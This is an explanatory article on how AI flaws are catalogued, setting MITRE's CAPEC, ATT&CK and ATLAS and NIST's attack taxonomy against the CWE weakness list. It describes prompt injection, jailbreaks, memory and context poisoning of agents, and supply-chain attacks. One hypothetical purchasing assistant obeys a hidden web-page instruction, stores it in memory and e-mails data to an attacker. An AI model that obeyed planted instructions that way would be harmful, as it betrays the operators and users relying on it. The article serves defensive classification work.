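# Attack-pattern catalogs and weakness catalogs for AI vulnerabilities

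## How software security came to keep attacks and weaknesses in separate lists

An attack-pattern catalog, or technique catalog, lists known ways of attacking computer systems. A weakness catalog lists the kinds of mistakes or conditions in those systems that let attacks succeed. Software security has one large public catalog of each type, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) for attacks and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) for weaknesses. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains both and links many entries in one to entries in the other.

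People who record flaws in AI systems are now deciding whether to keep attacks and weaknesses in separate lists, as software security does. A flaw here is any reportable fault, including harmful behavior that needs no attacker. Much of the discussion concerns two kinds of attack on language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the model reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its operator or user. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. A catalog could classify such cases by the attacker's method, the weakness that lets it work, or the effect, and could give each record several labels. MITRE faced much the same choice with ordinary software in the early 2000s.

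### SQL injection in three lists

A technique is a way of attacking a system, described from the attacker's side; the CAPEC term is "attack pattern". A weakness is a type of condition in a system's design, code, configuration or learned behavior that can make an attack possible. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular product or model. A third MITRE list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number and a public entry, called a CVE record. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), often the makers of the affected products, assign the numbers.

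SQL injection appears in all three lists. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database, and many websites build those commands by pasting in text that a visitor has typed. MITRE's weakness entry, *CWE-89*, gives the example of a program that lets users search for items they own. Its command requests every row where the owner is the logged-in user and the item name matches the typed text, which the program puts between single quotation marks. A user named wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after "name" closes the text early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Because 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and wiley receives the whole table, including other people's items.

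The technique wiley uses is CAPEC-66. It exploits the weakness CWE-89, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command", in which a program builds a command from outside input without removing the special meaning of characters such as the quotation mark. A vulnerability is an instance of that weakness in a specific product. MITRE's *CAPEC-66* cites CVE-2006-5525, a vulnerability in versions 7.9 and earlier of the website software PHP-Nuke. An attacker could use it to read and change data, including usernames and password hashes.

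PHP-Nuke's developers had tried to stop SQL injection with a denylist, a set of input patterns for the program to reject. An attacker could get past it by putting an empty comment, `/**/`, next to the SQL keyword UNION, which joins a second query to the first. The denylist blocked some spellings of the attack but left the weakness in place. A parameterized query addresses the weakness because the program sends the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the text cannot become part of the command.

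One weakness can lead to many vulnerabilities. In 2008, according to the CWE-89 entry, attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single SQL injection string that worked against many different programs. The attack used one technique and exploited one weakness, but each affected program had its own vulnerability and needed its own repair. The list of vulnerabilities is therefore much longer than the list of weaknesses. In *Know Your Weakest Link*, an article for CWE's fifteenth anniversary, Fasold counted 165,518 CVE records and nearly 1,000 weaknesses.

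CWE-89 can also cause errors when there is no attacker. The surname O'Reilly contains an apostrophe, the same character wiley typed, and a program that pastes the name straight into a command will produce a broken command. If the programmer strips out apostrophes, the attack may fail, but the database then holds the wrong name. MITRE uses this example to explain why filtering input is a weaker remedy than proper quoting and escaping.

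CVE records usually point to an entry in the weakness list. CVE-2015-9313, for example, covers a fault in versions of the WordPress plugin newstatpress before 1.0.5. The copy of the record in the database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, has the label CWE-89, which comes from the *Common Weakness Enumeration*. Security staff call assigning this label "mapping", and they use the same word for a link between entries in two catalogs. The label is meant to record the root cause, the weakness whose removal would have prevented the vulnerability. The record's one-sentence description gives only the attack's name, "SQL injection", so readers have to get the cause from the label.

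### Where the two lists came from

MITRE launched CVE in 1999, and MITRE's *History* traces CWE back to the CVE team's rough groupings. Those groupings mixed vulnerabilities, attacks, faults and other concepts. They were good enough for running CVE, but companies selling code-scanning tools needed a finer and more exact list to describe what their products could find.

In 2005 MITRE reworked the groupings for a project on measuring such tools, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran and the Department of Homeland Security funded. Steve Christey, later a co-founder of CWE, produced the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, or PLOVER. He worked from the bottom up, sorting more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities, each with its CVE number, under 290 types of weakness, fault and flaw.

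MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, the CWE anniversary report of September 2026, describes the disorder he was working against. Similar problems went by different names. Some descriptions focused on the method of attack and others on the consequence, but developers needed to know the condition that made exploitation possible. The three options for classifying AI flaws today are also method, consequence and condition.

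The first public draft of CWE appeared on the CVE website on March 15, 2006, and the list got its own site on September 22. By December, MITRE was collecting material from sixteen tool makers and other sources for a sixth draft. Version 1.0 followed in September 2008. Joe Jarzombek, who represented CWE's founding sponsor, the Department of Homeland Security, recalls in the MITRE anniversary report that the department paid for CWE to address the root causes of vulnerabilities. CVE would identify individual vulnerabilities so they could be tracked and fixed, while CWE would help developers stop repeating the same mistakes before a product shipped.

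Removing attack names from the weakness list took longer than creating the list. PLOVER had a heading "SQL injection", CWE kept it, and the title of CWE-89 was "SQL Injection" until April 2008. MITRE then changed the title six times in a little over two years, first to "Failure to Sanitize Data into SQL Queries", later to "Failure to Preserve SQL Query Structure", and in June 2010 to the present wording. Every new title describes something the program does wrong. The old name remains in parentheses at the end of the title and among the alternate terms, where MITRE calls it "a common attack-oriented phrase". Since such a well-understood weakness needed this much rewording, the first labels in a new field will probably be attack names too.

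MITRE released CAPEC, a catalog of attack patterns, in 2007, taking the idea from software engineering. The book *Design Patterns*, by Gamma, Helm, Johnson and Vlissides, had described standard solutions to recurring programming problems. MITRE's *New to CAPEC?* presents attack patterns as "design patterns for attackers", and according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its analysts derive them from close study of real exploits. CAPEC therefore generalizes from the ways people had broken into products, as CWE does from the faults people had found in them. CAPEC soon spread beyond software. In December 2010, MITRE's *News & Events* (2010) announced version 1.6, which added 75 patterns for physical attacks, social engineering (tricking people) and attacks on supply chains.

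Although the lists are separate, their concepts depend on each other. MITRE's *CAPEC Glossary* defines its terms in sequence, each building on the ones before. A weakness is a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could contribute to vulnerabilities. An exploit is an input or action that takes advantage of a weakness, and the existence of an exploit, "even if only theoretical", makes the weakness a vulnerability. An attack pattern is the common approach to exploiting a weakness. By these definitions, any description of an attack pattern assumes a weakness for it to exploit. A weakness depends less on the idea of an attack. It matters because it could lead to something exploitable, but one can describe it without naming any attack, as with O'Reilly.

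### What an entry contains

A CAPEC entry reads much like a set of instructions. CAPEC-66 opens with a description and two prerequisites: the application uses SQL queries, and it accepts user input without validating it properly. The second prerequisite is more or less the weakness over again, written as something for the attacker to look for. MITRE rates the skill required as low and lists no special resources. The longest part is the execution flow, which has three phases:

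- Explore: the attacker takes stock of what the application offers, for instance by following every link on the site.
- Experiment: the attacker types characters with special meaning in SQL, such as a single quotation mark, into each input and watches for errors. From the error messages the attacker guesses the form of the hidden query and refines the injected text step by step.
- Exploit: the attacker runs the finished query to read, change or delete data.

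The entry then lists the consequences (reading data, modifying it, running unauthorized commands, gaining privileges), the mitigations and the related weaknesses. CAPEC-66 links to CWE-89 and to CWE-1286, which concerns input with invalid syntax. MITRE explains in its guide for newcomers that an attack may need all of the listed weaknesses, some of them, or any single one. MITRE dropped the separate field for vulnerabilities in a revision of the data format, and the PHP-Nuke case appears in CAPEC-66 only as an example.

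The patterns form a hierarchy. A meta pattern is an abstract approach, such as Command Injection, the parent of CAPEC-66. A standard pattern is a specific technique, such as CAPEC-66 itself. Detailed patterns below it cover particular variations, such as Blind SQL Injection. CAPEC has no pattern for denial of service, which means crashing or overloading a system so that its users cannot reach it, because MITRE classes that as a consequence that many patterns can cause. MITRE does group patterns by effect or intent into what it calls categories, but it does not count a category as an attack pattern. The CAPEC team therefore considered filing by effect and kept it only for navigation.

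CWE entries have four levels as well. A pillar is the most abstract kind of weakness. Below it, a class describes a weakness without tying it to a language or technology. A base weakness is specific enough to come with methods of detection and prevention, and a variant is specific to one type of product. CWE-89 is a base weakness. Its parent class is CWE-943, which covers data queries in general, and its child variant is CWE-564, SQL injection in programs that use the Hibernate database library. MITRE prefers the base level for mapping vulnerabilities to root causes, though it warns against forcing a record into an entry that does not fit.

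The rest of CWE-89 follows the stages of a product's development and use. Under "modes of introduction", MITRE places the mistake in the implementation phase, when programmers write the code. The detection methods include automated static analysis, which examines code without running it, database scanners, and manual review, and MITRE rates the effectiveness of many of them. Each mitigation also belongs to a phase. Architects can choose a library that separates data from commands, programmers can escape special characters, and the staff who run the finished system can put a firewall in front of it. MITRE rates the firewall as moderately effective and suggests it for code that its owner cannot fix.

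The two entries give different advice because CAPEC-66 describes an attack and CWE-89 describes a weakness. The warning sign in CAPEC-66 is a burst of invalid queries reaching the database, which is evidence of an attack under way, while the detection methods in CWE-89 look for the fault before anyone attacks. CAPEC-66 lists strict input validation first, including filters for keywords such as UNION, and parameterized queries second, although the PHP-Nuke example on the same page describes a filter that failed. In CWE-89, MITRE puts libraries and parameterization first and treats input validation as a supplement. Neither entry is wrong, and they share their main remedies, but a developer who read only CAPEC-66 could easily start with input validation, the weaker remedy.

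MITRE expects developers to read both lists. The procedure in its *Engineering for Attacks* starts while a system is still a rough concept. A team picks out the CAPEC patterns that could be used against the system, follows the links to the CWE weaknesses those patterns exploit, and then removes the weaknesses by design or looks for them with code analysis and penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break in). The team works from the weakness list and uses the attack list to check its coverage. In 2011 the US Department of Defense required its development programs to report on their software assurance in terms of CWE, CAPEC and CVE. Programs were to use CVE for faults in commercial and open-source components, and CWE and CAPEC mainly for software they were building themselves.

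### CAPEC and ATT&CK

MITRE also maintains ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques and Common Knowledge), another list of attacker behavior that newcomers easily confuse with CAPEC. ATT&CK describes what intruders do throughout an operation, both before and after they get in, including persistence (keeping access), lateral movement (going from one machine to the next) and exfiltration (taking data out). MITRE bases it on threat intelligence (reports of what real intruders have done) and on the work of red teams, who imitate intruders.

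Suppose an attacker uses SQL injection to read password hashes from a PHP-Nuke site, recovers a password, uses it to log in to a second machine and copies files from there. CAPEC lists the first step as CAPEC-66. ATT&CK covers the later steps, which may not involve any mistake in code. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* therefore lists a connection to CWE only for CAPEC, though related CAPEC patterns and ATT&CK techniques are cross-referenced.

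MITRE recommends CAPEC for modeling threats to an application, training developers and penetration testing. It recommends ATT&CK for comparing network defenses, hunting for new threats, improving threat intelligence, imitating known adversaries, and defending against persistent, well-resourced groups, known as advanced persistent threats. The division seems to follow what each reader can change. A developer can rewrite a vulnerable query, but someone defending a network that runs other people's software mostly has to detect intruders. ATLAS, MITRE's later list of attacks on AI systems, follows the ATT&CK model.

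### Attacks with no listed weakness, and the lists today

Some CAPEC patterns have no counterpart in CWE. For version 3.9, the CAPEC team reviewed every pattern that still lacked a link to a weakness. MITRE's *News & Events* reports that the team added 58 links and explained in writing why the remaining patterns had none. It gives the example of social engineering, which CWE does not cover in the way that CAPEC presents it.

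This is probably because the glossary defines a weakness as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component, and an employee who believes a false phone call is none of those. The social engineering patterns don't strictly fit CAPEC's definition of an attack pattern either, since it refers to a weakness in the same kinds of component. MITRE kept them anyway, presumably because defenders need to know about such attacks whether or not there is a product to repair. Maintainers can add an attack to a technique catalog as soon as someone can describe it, but they can't add an entry to a weakness catalog until someone can say what was wrong with the system.

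Of the two lists, only CWE is still growing. MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9*, released on January 24, 2023, is still the current edition of CAPEC. It added four patterns, for a total of 559. In February 2023 MITRE asked CAPEC's users for "immediate feedback" in a short survey. The last item of CAPEC news is a March 13 notice that the survey had closed, and MITRE gives no reason there for the halt. The joint CWE/CAPEC Board of 2022 is now the CWE Board, and its mission statement in MITRE's *CWE Board* mentions only CWE, but that does not explain the halt either.

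MITRE released CWE 5.0 on October 28, 2026. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it contains 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new, or 1,477 entries including views and groupings. The list has covered hardware since 2020 and now also has entries for AI, such as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", whose title MITRE plainly modeled on that of CWE-89.

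## The case for filing by attack technique

MITRE organizes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), its catalog of attacks on AI systems, by technique. The main reason to file flaws this way is that people can usually see what an attacker did to a language model but often can't tell what in the model let the attack work.

After an SQL injection, a developer can find the faulty line of code and rewrite it. A language model has no such line to fix, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers set in training, and engineers usually can't tell which of them led it to follow an instruction hidden in an e-mail. Customers who use the model over the internet can't examine the numbers at all. But they may well have logs showing that an agent opened the e-mail, saved a note to its memory and later sent a file to an unfamiliar address. Staff can describe and name that sequence and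 warn others the day they see it, even if nobody ever agrees on the cause.

A technique catalog can also include attacks that exploit no fault in any particular product. In March 2026 MITRE added AI Service Proxies, which covers attackers who get access to AI models through resellers. The resellers spread the traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes misuse hard to spot. According to the entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalog's July data file, attackers can use this access to generate malicious commands or to copy a model by training another one on its answers. Like CAPEC's social engineering patterns, this technique may have no corresponding weakness to list.

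Security staff can act on a technique directly. A red team can try it on its own company's systems, and monitoring staff can watch for it. The software consultancy Thoughtworks reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. A mathematical proof announced in June by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) gives some further support for filing by technique. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and NIST presents it as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. People doing that monitoring need descriptions of what to look for.

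One description can also cover several companies' products. ATLAS has an entry for creating a proxy, a stand-in for the target model on which attackers can develop an attack offline. This is worth doing only if attacks sometimes carry over from one model to another. ATLAS also cites a Pillar Security report on an attack through the configuration files of GitHub Copilot and Cursor, coding assistants from rival companies. A technique catalog needs only one entry for that attack, however many assistants are vulnerable to it.

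### How ATLAS is organized

MITRE built ATLAS with Microsoft and other contributors. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, it began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and took its present name in 2021. Its top level, as in ATT&CK, is the tactic, the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. The July 2026 file has 16 tactics, and 14 of them have counterparts in ATT&CK, including Reconnaissance, Persistence and Exfiltration. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Model access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to using a product that contains the model. Staging is preparation, such as training a proxy model or crafting data to feed the target.

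Techniques are the ways of reaching a tactic's goal, and sub-techniques are their variations. AI Supply Chain Compromise, for example, is a way of gaining initial access by tampering with something the victim will later install or train on. Its sub-techniques include compromising hardware, AI software, data and the model itself. According to MITRE, an attacker can compromise AI software by corrupting a legitimate package, or by publishing a malicious one under a name that language models tend to invent when they recommend software. The attacker can also publish a harmless package and release a malicious version once many people use it.

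Each technique entry has a description, the dates it was created and last changed, and a maturity level based on the evidence behind it. It also lists the kinds of system the technique applies to (predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or an organization's ordinary "enterprise" systems) and sometimes a matching ATT&CK technique. Unlike a CAPEC entry, it has no field for a related weakness.

The catalog also includes mitigations, which are defensive measures against specific techniques, and case studies, which break attacks down into the techniques the attackers used (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). One MITRE case study, linked from the AI Service Proxies entry, covers "LLM jacking", in which attackers take over victims' AI service accounts and resell the access. MITRE also uses the catalog to analyze new events; for example, MITRE (2026) mapped the behavior of the open-source agent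 OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques.

### AI Agent Context Poisoning, from tactic to incident

In September 2025 MITRE added a group of techniques for attacking AI agents. It had developed most of them with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. In one technique, AI Agent Context Poisoning, an attacker makes a lasting change to what an agent says or does by tampering with its context. The context is the text the agent's language model works from at a given moment, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and anything it has retrieved from memory.

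Suppose a company's AI purchasing assistant reads a supplier's web page with a hidden instruction to remember this supplier as the most reliable. The assistant saves the note. A week later, an employee who has never seen the page asks for a recommendation, and the assistant names that supplier. The attacker's goal is Persistence, or keeping access.

The technique has two sub-techniques, which differ in how long the change lasts. In Memory, the attacker alters what the model carries over into future chats, as in the purchasing example. In Thread, the malicious instruction lasts only for the rest of one conversation, though Zenity notes that a conversation may run over several sessions. A related technique, Modify AI Agent Configuration, has a wider effect than either because the attacker changes a settings file, which affects every agent that shares it.

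These distinctions matter for both cleanup and prevention. Starting a new conversation removes a poisoned thread, but a poisoned memory remains until someone finds and deletes it. A changed settings file also affects new agents until someone restores it. For Memory, the natural mitigation is to control what the agent may save, for instance by asking the user before it stores anything it read on an outside page. These measures don't require knowing why the model obeyed the hidden line.

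The Memory sub-technique has since turned up in real use. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unofficial wiki about the catalog, dates Microsoft's confirmation to February 2026. If the date is right, MITRE listed the technique about five months before the public learned that attackers were using it, which is good evidence that a technique catalog can be early.

### What the maturity levels mean

A catalog that adds techniques early will include some that no attacker has used. MITRE introduced the maturity field in September 2025 to mark the difference. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels by the evidence each requires:

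- Feasible: someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has been effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

AI Supply Chain Compromise includes entries at all three levels. MITRE rates tampering with the hardware supply chain as feasible, replacing an image in a victim's container registry (a store of packaged software that may include models) as demonstrated, and compromising AI software as realized. The sources for the last entry include a notice about PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. An attacker had compromised a package that PyTorch's nightly test versions depended on, putting anyone who installed a nightly version between December 25 and December 30, 2022 at risk.

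The level records how good the evidence is, not how dangerous or difficult the technique is. MITRE rates reading a victim's journal and conference papers as only feasible, although anyone can do it, presumably because no incident report has established that an attacker did. A technique can also have a higher level than its sub-techniques. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is rated realized, but all three of its sub-techniques (datasets, models and agent configurations) are rated only demonstrated, so a reader who checked only the sub-techniques would underestimate the evidence.

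A "realized" rating also depends on somebody reporting the incident. If a company discovers a poisoned memory and quietly deletes it, the rating does not change. Defenders can therefore be fairly confident that attackers have used a technique rated "realized", but attackers may also already be using some techniques rated "demonstrated".

### NIST's attack taxonomy

NIST has its own attack-centered scheme, which is older in spirit and much coarser. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST report AI 100-2, classify attacks by five criteria:

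- the type of AI system, predictive or generative
- the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack takes place
- the attacker's goals, meaning the properties of the system the attacker wants to violate
- the attacker's capabilities and access
- the attacker's knowledge, for example of how the model learned

Someone who can alter training data has a different capability from someone who can only type prompts, and someone who knows a model's internals can attack it in ways an ordinary user can't. ATLAS has no equivalent of this sorting by capability and knowledge, though its AI Model Access tactic partly overlaps with it.

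The report's index groups attacks mainly by goal. Availability violations stop a system from working properly, integrity violations corrupt its output, and privacy compromises extract information. For generative systems, the index adds misuse violations. It also has a group for supply chain attacks, although a supply chain is a route into a system that an attacker could use for any of these goals. Cisco, which employs one of the report's authors, says the index covers both "techniques and violations" and was meant to make them easier to cite in other work.

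The index lists 23 numbered attacks under these groups. Prompt Injection has a single number, NISTAML.018, but appears under four goals, because an attacker can use it to disable a system, corrupt its answers, extract private data or misuse the model. Model Poisoning has three numbers, one each as an availability attack, an integrity attack and a supply chain attack. Two people recording prompt injections will therefore use the same number even if the attackers wanted different things, but they may use different numbers for model poisonings. Some entries, such as Misaligned Outputs and Leaking Information from User Interactions, are really outcomes, so even a taxonomy of attacks doesn't fully separate method from effect.

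Vassilev and colleagues exclude faults that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. ATLAS has the same limit by design, since its techniques describe what adversaries may do. An assistant that answers a sick person's ordinary question with dangerous advice has a reportable flaw, but neither scheme has a category for it. Recording all flaws in AI systems therefore requires more than a technique catalog.

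NIST (2026) is extending its scheme in a draft report with the same title, released on November 9, 2026. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. Comments are open until December 18.

### Do the entries multiply?

Critics of technique catalogs usually object that attackers can reword an attack endlessly. A prompt that fails in English may work in another language, as a poem, or as dialogue in a play. If each variation gets an entry, the catalog becomes a longer version of the denylist that failed to protect PHP-Nuke, and it will always lag behind new attacks. Defenders reply that maintainers can list variations as sub-techniques and merge entries that turn out to describe the same thing.

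MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS with 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques, and MITRE's September 2025 notes list 66 and 46. Later counts come from organizations that follow the catalog, namely Vectra AI, CyberDefenders and the training company EC-Council (*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, 2026).

| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
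| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 | MITRE |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| May 2026 | – | about 101 | – | – | 57 | CyberDefenders |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170, probably including sub-techniques | – | 35 | 57 | EC-Council |

Updates have also become more frequent. MITRE's updates page lists 18 from June 2021 to October 2025, or roughly one every three months, with none between March and October 2024. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports the change as part of MITRE's account of a project that ended with the April 2026 updates. The project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies, with much of the work on agents and language models. It also added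 a maturity-level filter to the website. Sixteen companies contributed, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Filing by technique does not by itself keep a catalog current, as CAPEC's long halt shows, and someone still has to do the work every month.

The catalog's growth would support the objection only if the new entries were rewordings of old ones, and most don't seem to be. In September 2025 MITRE added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. Besides context poisoning, they include stealing passwords from an agent's configuration, finding out which tools an agent can use, and sending data out through one of those tools. These are different attacks, added because agents had gained memories, tools and passwords, and most would have made little sense before then. By contrast, translating a hidden instruction from English into French would not require a new entry.

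Sub-techniques account for part of ATLAS's growth, though a smaller share than in ATT&CK. When MITRE introduced sub-techniques in ATT&CK, it consolidated 266 techniques into 156 and added 260 sub-techniques, according to Reiber, Kennedy and Peris in *AttackIQ Includes MITRE ATT&CK's New Sub-Techniques for Customers*. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques as of October 2026 in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks. Sub-techniques therefore make up about three-quarters of the net increase since the consolidation. In ATLAS they made up only about two-fifths of the increase between the 2021 launch and November 2025, and the number of top-level techniques has more than tripled since the launch. The difference may be due to age, since a young catalog has more new territory to cover and MITRE consolidated ATT&CK only after it had grown large.

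MITRE appears to have begun tidying ATLAS too. In September 2025 it renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, replacing a product feature's name with a broader term. The unofficial wiki lists Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool as a February 2026 addition. By July the data file referred to a broader technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which had a sub-technique for datasets, so MITRE may be grouping such entries under one parent.

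Merging techniques creates work for anyone who has already labeled records with the old numbers. In ATT&CK's April 2026 release, MITRE withdrew the technique Impair Defenses, merged it and two of its sub-techniques into a new parent, and gave the remaining sub-techniques new numbers. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* notes that MITRE published a conversion table to help users move their data. Monthly releases make it easier to add techniques quickly, but users may have to update their labels more often.

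The change history mostly answers the complaint about rewording, but it does less to answer the related complaint that many techniques may come down to the same few problems. Between September 2025 and August 2026, the number of techniques and sub-techniques rose by about half, from 112 to 170 if EC-Council's figure includes both. The number of mitigations rose by about a third, from 26 to 35, so there are now more techniques per mitigation. That is weak evidence, since MITRE may be slower to write mitigations, but single incidents show the same pattern. If the purchasing assistant obeyed a hidden line on a web page, saved it to memory and later e-mailed a price list to the attacker, an analyst could file the incident under prompt injection, context poisoning and exfiltration through an agent's tool. The three labels give monitoring staff three places to catch the attack, but a developer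 would still have to work out whether the incident needs three repairs or one.

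## The case for filing by weakness

An analyst who files by weakness would probably find two weaknesses to fix in the purchasing assistant incident. The assistant's software put text from a stranger's web page into the same prompt as the company's instructions. The assistant also had permission to e-mail outsiders, although its job was only to recommend suppliers. The first weakness also led to the poisoned memory, since the assistant saved the note only because it mistook the page's text for an instruction. Supporters of filing by weakness want the record to name these weaknesses because developers can fix them but can't change what attackers try.

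### Why repair a type of weakness

Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, made the general case in an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns*. He argues that when one mistake keeps producing vulnerabilities, a team spends more by treating each as a separate event than it would by removing the mistake. Fixing a whole class of weakness also means fewer alerts and patches later. Summers suggests starting with the weaknesses that are most frequent or most harmful in a company's own systems. He gives no figures for the savings, and he concedes that security monitoring staff can't do this alone, because it takes engineers' time and managers have to make room for it.

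A recent case illustrates his point. In server-side request forgery (SSRF, CWE-918), an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses, often one inside the company's network. vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability reports, describes a product with AI features whose developers had already patched this weakness once but missed three places: the address setting for Ollama (a program for running language models locally), the AI recommendation feature, and a scheduled notification job. Anyone with a valid login could still use these to reach internal services. A developer who had searched the code for every instance of CWE-918, not just the reported ones, might well have found all three.

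Summers also argues that the words teams use affect how they respond to incidents. The industry has talked mostly about vulnerabilities and attacks for decades, and he thinks this keeps teams in a "reactive cycle". If staff call the purchasing incident a prompt injection, the obvious response is to block the attacker's sentence, but if they describe it as an assistant with permission to e-mail anyone, the obvious response is to remove that permission. This is plausible, and the long effort to get attack names out of CWE titles suggests that MITRE believes it, but Summers doesn't cite a study showing that teams with different vocabularies behave differently.

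The interview also addresses the complaint that people can see an attack but not its cause. Summers points out that a growing majority of CVE records now have a weakness label from the CNA, which usually has direct knowledge of the vulnerability and access to the product. The company that wrote an assistant's software, for example, can check how it builds prompts, which an outsider may have to guess. This is only a partial answer for AI, because even that company usually can't tell what in the model made it follow the attacker's instructions.

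Jonathan Spring of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applies the weakness argument to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, the page for CWE's selection of AI entries, cites his VulnCon 2026 talk, "AI Systems Are Software Systems", and his August 2023 article with Christine Lai, "Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception". If AI systems are software systems, the existing weakness list already applies to them. A language model runs inside a program with files, user accounts and network connections, and a missing permission check in that program is the same mistake as in any other.

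Some people who want to file by weakness would not use CWE. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate database that gives each AI vulnerability its own number and an "AI-CWE" label for its type. The proposed record has a separate field for the root cause, such as a flaw in the model, weak safeguards or a problem with the data, whereas a CWE label is meant to cover both the type and the root cause. A separate list would have more room for AI weaknesses, but its maintainers would have to copy many existing CWE entries or refer readers to CWE for them.

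MITRE has put its AI entries in CWE, and its reasoning partly answers the objection that a language model has no faulty line of code to find. MITRE says that most CWE entries describe potentially insecure behavior, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or, as in machine learning, data. On this reading, a weakness can exist even if nobody can say which of a model's parameters produce it. MITRE adds that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them.

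### The AI view

A view is a selection of CWE entries for a particular group of readers. MITRE released the AI view, CWE-1448, on April 30, 2026 as part of CWE 4.20. The view contained 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. All 17 existed before the release, in which MITRE added no new weaknesses. Four of the 17 are in MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*.

CWE-1039 is titled "Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism". It covers products that recognize images, sounds or other complex data and fail to deal with inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. Suppose a few stickers on a stop sign make a car's camera system classify it as a speed limit sign. If the car's software accepts that reading without further checks, it has this weakness.

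CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", applies when a product uses a model's output without checking it properly. MITRE gives the example of a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but not what the model sent back. This allowed cross-site scripting, in which a script planted in a web page runs in another person's browser. *CWE-1426*, a page on a mirror of the CVE data, lists three vulnerabilities with this label. One allowed data to leak through the AI plugin of Mattermost, a workplace chat program, and another let attackers bypass a security feature in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code.

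CWE-1434 covers insecure settings that a product uses when it runs a generative AI or machine-learning model. Temperature, a common setting, controls how random each word choice is. A high temperature may suit a story generator, but a pharmacy that used it for dosage instructions could get a different answer each time, and some would be wrong. *CWE-1434 Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters*, a copy of the MITRE entry, includes the risk that such errors spread to other systems when important decisions depend on the output. These errors can occur without an attacker, so a weakness catalog can include some flaws that ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy leave out.

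The fourth entry is CWE-1427, on prompt injection. All four describe something that "the product" does or fails to do, which makes them practical because a developer can usually change the product without touching the model. An analyst could file a jailbreak under CWE-1426 if the product failed to check the model's answer against its content policy, but none of the 17 entries describes the model's own failure to refuse or a model corrupted by tampered training data.

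The other 13 weaknesses are ordinary software faults. They fall roughly into five groups.

| What goes wrong | CWE entries | How it can happen in an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| The product runs outside text as a command or as code | 77, 78, 94, 95, 1336 | An agent passes a model's answer to the operating system, which runs it |
| The product sends out text without escaping it | 79, 116 | A chatbot's answer contains a script that runs in the reader's browser |
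| The product handles files or stored data carelessly | 22, 434, 502 | Opening a downloaded model file starts a program hidden inside it |
| The product sends requests to addresses an attacker chose | 918 | An assistant fetches a page from the company's internal network for an outsider |
| The product has too much access, or gives it to others | 250, 862 | An assistant that only needs to summarize mail can also delete it |

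CWE-502 covers products that turn stored data back into live program objects without making sure the data is safe. Many AI developers download models that other people have trained, so they often load files containing such data. vuln.today lists a vulnerability of this type in PyTorch 2.10.0 (CVE-2026-4538), and a working exploit for it is public. The vulnerability does not depend on what a model has learned.

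An old weakness entry can cover a new problem. CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", applies when a product performs an operation with more privileges than the operation needs. MITRE now lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term for it, a phrase people use about AI agents that have more tools, permissions or independence than their work requires. The purchasing assistant's permission to e-mail outsiders is an example of this weakness. The remedy, giving each program only the access it needs, long predates language models.

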